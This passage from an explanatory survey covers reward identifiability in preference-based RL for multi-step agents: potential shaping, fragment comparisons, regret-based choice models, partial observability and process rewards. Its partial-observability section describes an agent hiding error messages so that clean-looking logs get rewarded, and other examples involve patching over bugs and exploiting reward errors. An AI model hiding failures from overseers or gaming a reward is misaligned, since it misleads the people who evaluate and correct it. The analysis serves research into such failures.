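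Diversity could still matter for people outside the original set. Suppose the shared features are accuracy and humour, and every existing user cares only about accuracy. Their choices determine all their rewards but provide no information about the humour feature, so the learned version of that feature would be unreliable for a new user who values humour. Diverse users might also help the learner estimate the features from less data. Kang's theorems establish neither benefit, since they cover a fixed set of users and their constants do not show how the amount of data required depends on diversity.

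The simulations don't settle the matter either. In the online experiment, ten users with diverse weights each had 100 prompts and 100 possible responses, and Kang ran the learner once for each of three values of $\eta$. Cumulative regret levelled off in all three runs, although with $\eta=1$ the learner still made occasional mistakes after 379,000 of the 400,000 rounds. No run used users with similar tastes for comparison.

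## When the reward is given step by step but whole sequences are compared

An agent that repairs software or books travel takes many steps before anyone judges the result. At each step it is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. Suppose each such transition has its own true reward $R(s,a,s')$. A trajectory is the whole sequence of transitions from start to finish, and its return is the total

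$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount $\gamma$, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose people choose between trajectories according to the multinomial-logit model, with the return in place of the reward. Then the recovery theorem applies, with each trajectory treated as one response. A fitted return with zero excess loss equals the true return on every supported trajectory, up to a constant for each starting state. But the loss depends only on returns, so it does not determine the reward at each step.

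### Different step rewards with the same totals

Suppose a coding agent first runs the tests or skips them, and then fixes the bug or patches over it. With no discounting, these two sets of step rewards give the same returns:

| Trajectory | True step rewards | Rival step rewards | Return under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests, then fix | −1, 3 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Run tests, then patch | −1, 1 | 2, −2 | 0 |
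| Skip tests, then fix | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Skip tests, then patch | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Running the tests gets a reward of −1 under the true reward and +2 under the rival. Yet both predict the same preference probabilities between complete trajectories, such as a 73% chance that people prefer the first to the third.

The rival is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with $\Phi=0$ at states where the task ends, and set

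$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In the table, the potential is 3 after running the tests and 0 elsewhere. The agent gains 3 on entering that state and loses 3 on leaving it. Over any sequence of $n$ transitions, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$G'=G+\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential is zero at the end of a complete trajectory, so the trajectory's return changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. This is the prompt-wise shift again, with the starting state as the prompt.

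Shaping can change rewards especially freely when the sequences are text. If each token is a step, the state is all the text so far, and every unfinished text can have its own potential. The reward for any token before the last could then be any number, as long as later rewards compensate. Shaping can change rewards less freely when the agent can reach the same state by several routes. For example, if two actions lead from one state to the same next state, shaping adds the same amount to both rewards, so the difference between them is fixed.

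### Whole trajectories and fragments

Skalse and colleagues assume that the noise level and the discount are known. Their Theorem 3.9 shows that unlimited comparisons between all possible trajectories from the starting states determine the step reward up to exactly two changes: potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and arbitrary changes to unreachable transitions, which no trajectory from a starting state contains. The potential must be the same at every starting state because people also compare trajectories with different starts. If they only compare responses to the same prompt, the starting potential can vary from prompt to prompt.

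The proof shows why shaping is the only ambiguity on reachable transitions. If two step rewards have returns that differ by a constant, we can compare trajectories that take the same route to a reachable state $s$ and then continue differently. The difference between the total returns is the same for all these trajectories, and so is the difference on the route, so the difference after $s$ must be the same however the trajectory continues. It therefore depends only on $s$, and this function of $s$ is the potential.

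Comparing fragments, which can start and stop anywhere, reveals much more. By Theorem 3.8, comparisons between all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model with rewards multiplied by $\beta$, then

$$R(s,a,s')=\frac1\beta\log\frac{P(\text{transition preferred})}{P(\text{empty fragment preferred})}.$$

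In the example with $\beta=1$, people would prefer running the tests to doing nothing 27% of the time under the true reward and 88% under the rival reward. A fragment that stops after the tests still includes the potential of its last state, which would cancel in a complete trajectory. Fragments can also begin in states that the agent never reaches from the start.

The empty fragment fixes the overall level of the reward. If all fragments have the same length and there is no discounting, adding a constant to every step's reward changes no choice probability. But it can change which policy is best, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward turns the loss into a gain of 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.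 In their experiments with tasks of this kind, the usual method performed catastrophically without a correction. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds 50 pairs with synthetic labels to each dataset to compensate.

### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Shaping does no harm if the developer only wants the best policy in the same environment. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from $Q(s,a)$ for every action, so the ranking of actions in each state stays the same. The policy that maximises return with a KL penalty does not change either.

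It can do harm if an algorithm evaluates each step separately, or if the task may end in a state that was not an end state before. If the coding agent had to stop after its first step, skipping the tests would score higher under the true reward (0 against −1), but running them would score higher under the rival (2 against 0). The state after the tests would then be an end state, but its potential under the rival would still be 3. Shaping preserves the best policies under changed transition probabilities only if the discount stays the same and every end state has potential zero.

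Unreachable transitions are a more serious problem in a new environment. Suppose the agent trains in a sandbox with no network access. No trajectory there includes emailing a customer, so the fitted reward for doing so could be anything. Once the agent is deployed with network access, that reward can determine what the agent does.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues concerns a different ambiguity, which arises when the data determine only the average reward of an action over its possible outcomes. Suppose deploying an update succeeds half the time, with a reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 2, as it would be with rewards of −125.5 for success and 129.5 for failure. If 90% of updates succeed in a new environment, the true average rises to 3.6, but the average under the second pair of rewards falls to −100. By the theorem, rewards that fit the original averages can be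 chosen to make the new average equal any number, for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

This ambiguity affects $Q$-functions and expert demonstrations. Comparisons between trajectories avoid it, because a successful update and a failed one are different trajectories, and people's choices between them reveal the difference. It also disappears if the reward is known not to depend on an action's outcome. The ambiguity matters for agents whose rewards come from demonstrations. One example is StepAgent, which the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes as inferring step rewards from successful trajectories.

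### If people judge decisions instead of totals

People who see only that one agent ran the tests and another skipped them may well prefer the first, because they expect it to do better later. Knox and colleagues therefore propose that people judge a fragment by its regret, meaning how much expected return its actions gave up compared with the best available actions. If $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the best achievable expected returns with and without the first action fixed, the regret of a fragment is

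$$\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and people choose by the Bradley-Terry model with minus this sum as the reward.

In the coding example, the best return is 2 after running the tests and 1 after skipping them. Running them has a regret of 0 and skipping them a regret of 1, so people who judged by regret would favour running the tests 73% of the time. If they judged only the reward within the fragment, they would favour it 27% of the time. Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a delivery game on a grid, and the regret model predicted them better.

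Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited regret-based choices between all fragments of a given length identify the set of best policies. Only fragments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret, the lowest possible, so the top-ranked fragments reveal those actions. This holds even if people never err and the discount is unknown. The same paper shows that choices based on total reward can fail to identify the best policies when people never err, when trajectories can have different lengths, or when fragments have one step and the discount is unknown. This does not contradict Skalse and colleagues, who assume a known discount and noisy choices, and whose fragments can differ in length.

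The regret model identifies the best policies in one environment but determines the reward less precisely. Regret depends on the reward only through the advantage, $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. Skalse and colleagues show that neither potential shaping nor moving reward between an action's outcomes changes the advantage. Theorem 4.2 therefore applies to regret-based choices, and a reward learned from them may fail when outcome probabilities change.

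*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people judge regret but the developer fits total reward, the fitted "reward" is the advantage. This is the true reward, averaged over outcomes, after shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. In the coding example, running the tests scores 0 and skipping them scores −1. An exact fit keeps the best policies, but small errors can make the agent perform badly. The best action in every state should score zero. If it scores 0.1 at each of four steps in a loop, each circuit adds 0.4 to the total, and an agent that maximises the total may go round forever. Subtracting the highest score in each state from every action's score there prevents this. In 90 small simulated tasks, full reinforcement learning on the corrected scores performed the same as taking the highest-scoring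 action.

The two models agree when people compare complete responses to the same prompt. A response's regret is the best possible return from the prompt minus the response's own return, and the best possible return cancels because it is the same for both responses. Which model is right matters when people compare unfinished responses, or when outcomes depend partly on chance.

### If people see only part of what happened

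Agents do much of their work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a person who sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(\tau\mid o)$ about which trajectory $\tau$ produced it. The person then chooses by the Bradley-Terry model, using the expected return

$$(BG)(o)=\sum_\tau B(\tau\mid o)\,G(\tau).$$

Suppose a clean log could come from a proper installation, with a true return of 5, or from one where the agent hid the error messages, with a true return of 1. A person who gives these cases probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 values the clean log at $0.9\times5+0.1\times1=4.6$. A developer who assumes that people see everything will fit a return of 4.6 to both installations, which overrates hiding the errors by 3.6.

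Knowing the person's belief corrects the choice model but does not determine the two returns. Returns of 4 for the proper installation and 10 for the other also average $0.9\times4+0.1\times10=4.6$, so they predict exactly the same choices, but they make hiding errors the better policy.

Lang and colleagues characterise this ambiguity exactly. Another return $\tilde G$ fits all the choice probabilities if and only if

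$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad BG'=0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is itself a return that some state reward could produce. In the example, $G'$ is −1 for the proper installation and 9 for hiding errors, which averages to zero under the person's belief. Unlike potential shaping, this changes the difference in return between two trajectories, so it can change the best policy.

The requirement that $G'$ come from a state reward can remove the ambiguity. If the same states also occur in trajectories that people can distinguish, those comparisons may determine the states' rewards. This determines the return completely in one of the paper's installation examples but not in another. Lang and colleagues ran tests with simulated people in four settings. The standard method found the best policy in none, while modelling the person's belief found it in three. They attribute one of these three successes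 to luck because the return was still ambiguous there.

They prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the return. But nobody has a full model of what a labeler believes about thousands of lines of logs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests prompting a model to take the evaluator's point of view, and testing this first on synthetic people in small environments, where the ambiguity can be calculated. *RLHS* (2025) instead proposes asking people for feedback after they have experienced the outcome, since they are usually more certain about the past than the future. This helps if the outcome reveals what the agent hid.

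### Process rewards for language-model agents

Developers want rewards for individual steps because one verdict at the end of a long task gives little guidance about which steps helped. But "process reward" can refer to several quantities. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as whether a step is correct, but notes that others use it for the chance that a partial solution will succeed. A correct step can leave that chance unchanged.

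Direct preference optimisation produces a step reward without being asked for one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the implicit reward for each token satisfies

$$\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}=R(s,a)+V(s')-V(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the best policy under the KL penalty and $V$ is its expected future reward, including the penalty. The implicit reward is therefore the true one after shaping by $V$. In the coding example with $\eta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, it is 0.33 for running the tests and −0.49 for skipping them, although the true rewards are −1 and 0.

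*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train agents. Its method, iStar, fits a model to pairs of successful and unsuccessful trajectories, uses the model's log ratio to the previous policy as the reward for each step, and combines this with a reward for the outcome. The paper shows that the objective is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model with step rewards, so the learned step reward is consistent with the comparisons, but many others would fit equally well. The choice among them matters because iStar scores each action by its own step reward, without adding later ones. The shaped reward suits this use, but the true reward in the coding example would discourage running the tests.

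In a simulated online shop, adding iStar to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm raised the success rate from 77.4% to 86.5%, and in a box-pushing puzzle from 86.3% to 91.7%. These gains show that the step rewards are useful for training, but they can be useful without being the true rewards. In both tasks an automatic check labels the trajectories. If it always ranks success above failure, the labels don't determine even how much the return of a successful trajectory exceeds that of a failed one.

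Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that comparing only whole trajectories need not make learning a good policy much harder, if the data cover the individual states and actions that the policy will use. Errors at different steps can cancel within one trajectory. But if many trajectories pass through the same state and their total rewards are all estimated nearly correctly, the error accumulated before that state must be nearly the same for all of them, and so must the error accumulated after it. This is an approximate version of the argument that produced the potential.

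Jia and colleagues' bound can be much smaller than one that depends on whole trajectories. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and the state records only the step number. Compared with random choice, a policy that always takes the first action makes its trajectory $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as probable, but makes each action it takes only twice as probable. The bound depends on the second figure. This advantage disappears for text, because the state contains every earlier token, so covering the last state means covering the whole trajectory.

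They also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward without changing which policies are best, while using a $Q$-function can change which are best. Suppose an agent can finish at once for a reward of 2, or take a three-step route that earns 1 at the end. Using $Q$ as the step reward gives the longer route 1 at every step, for a total of 3, so the agent picks the worse route.

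Training on outcomes may still teach a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces TIPS, in which a model labels each step as valid or not and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Only the final prediction is rewarded. According to the paper, this favours accurate checking of steps when the final prediction depends on it, but the outcome data do not enforce that dependence. A model that predicts the outcome correctly but labels the steps wrongly receives the same reward as one that gets both right, so accurate step labels must come from what the model has already learned and how it generalises.
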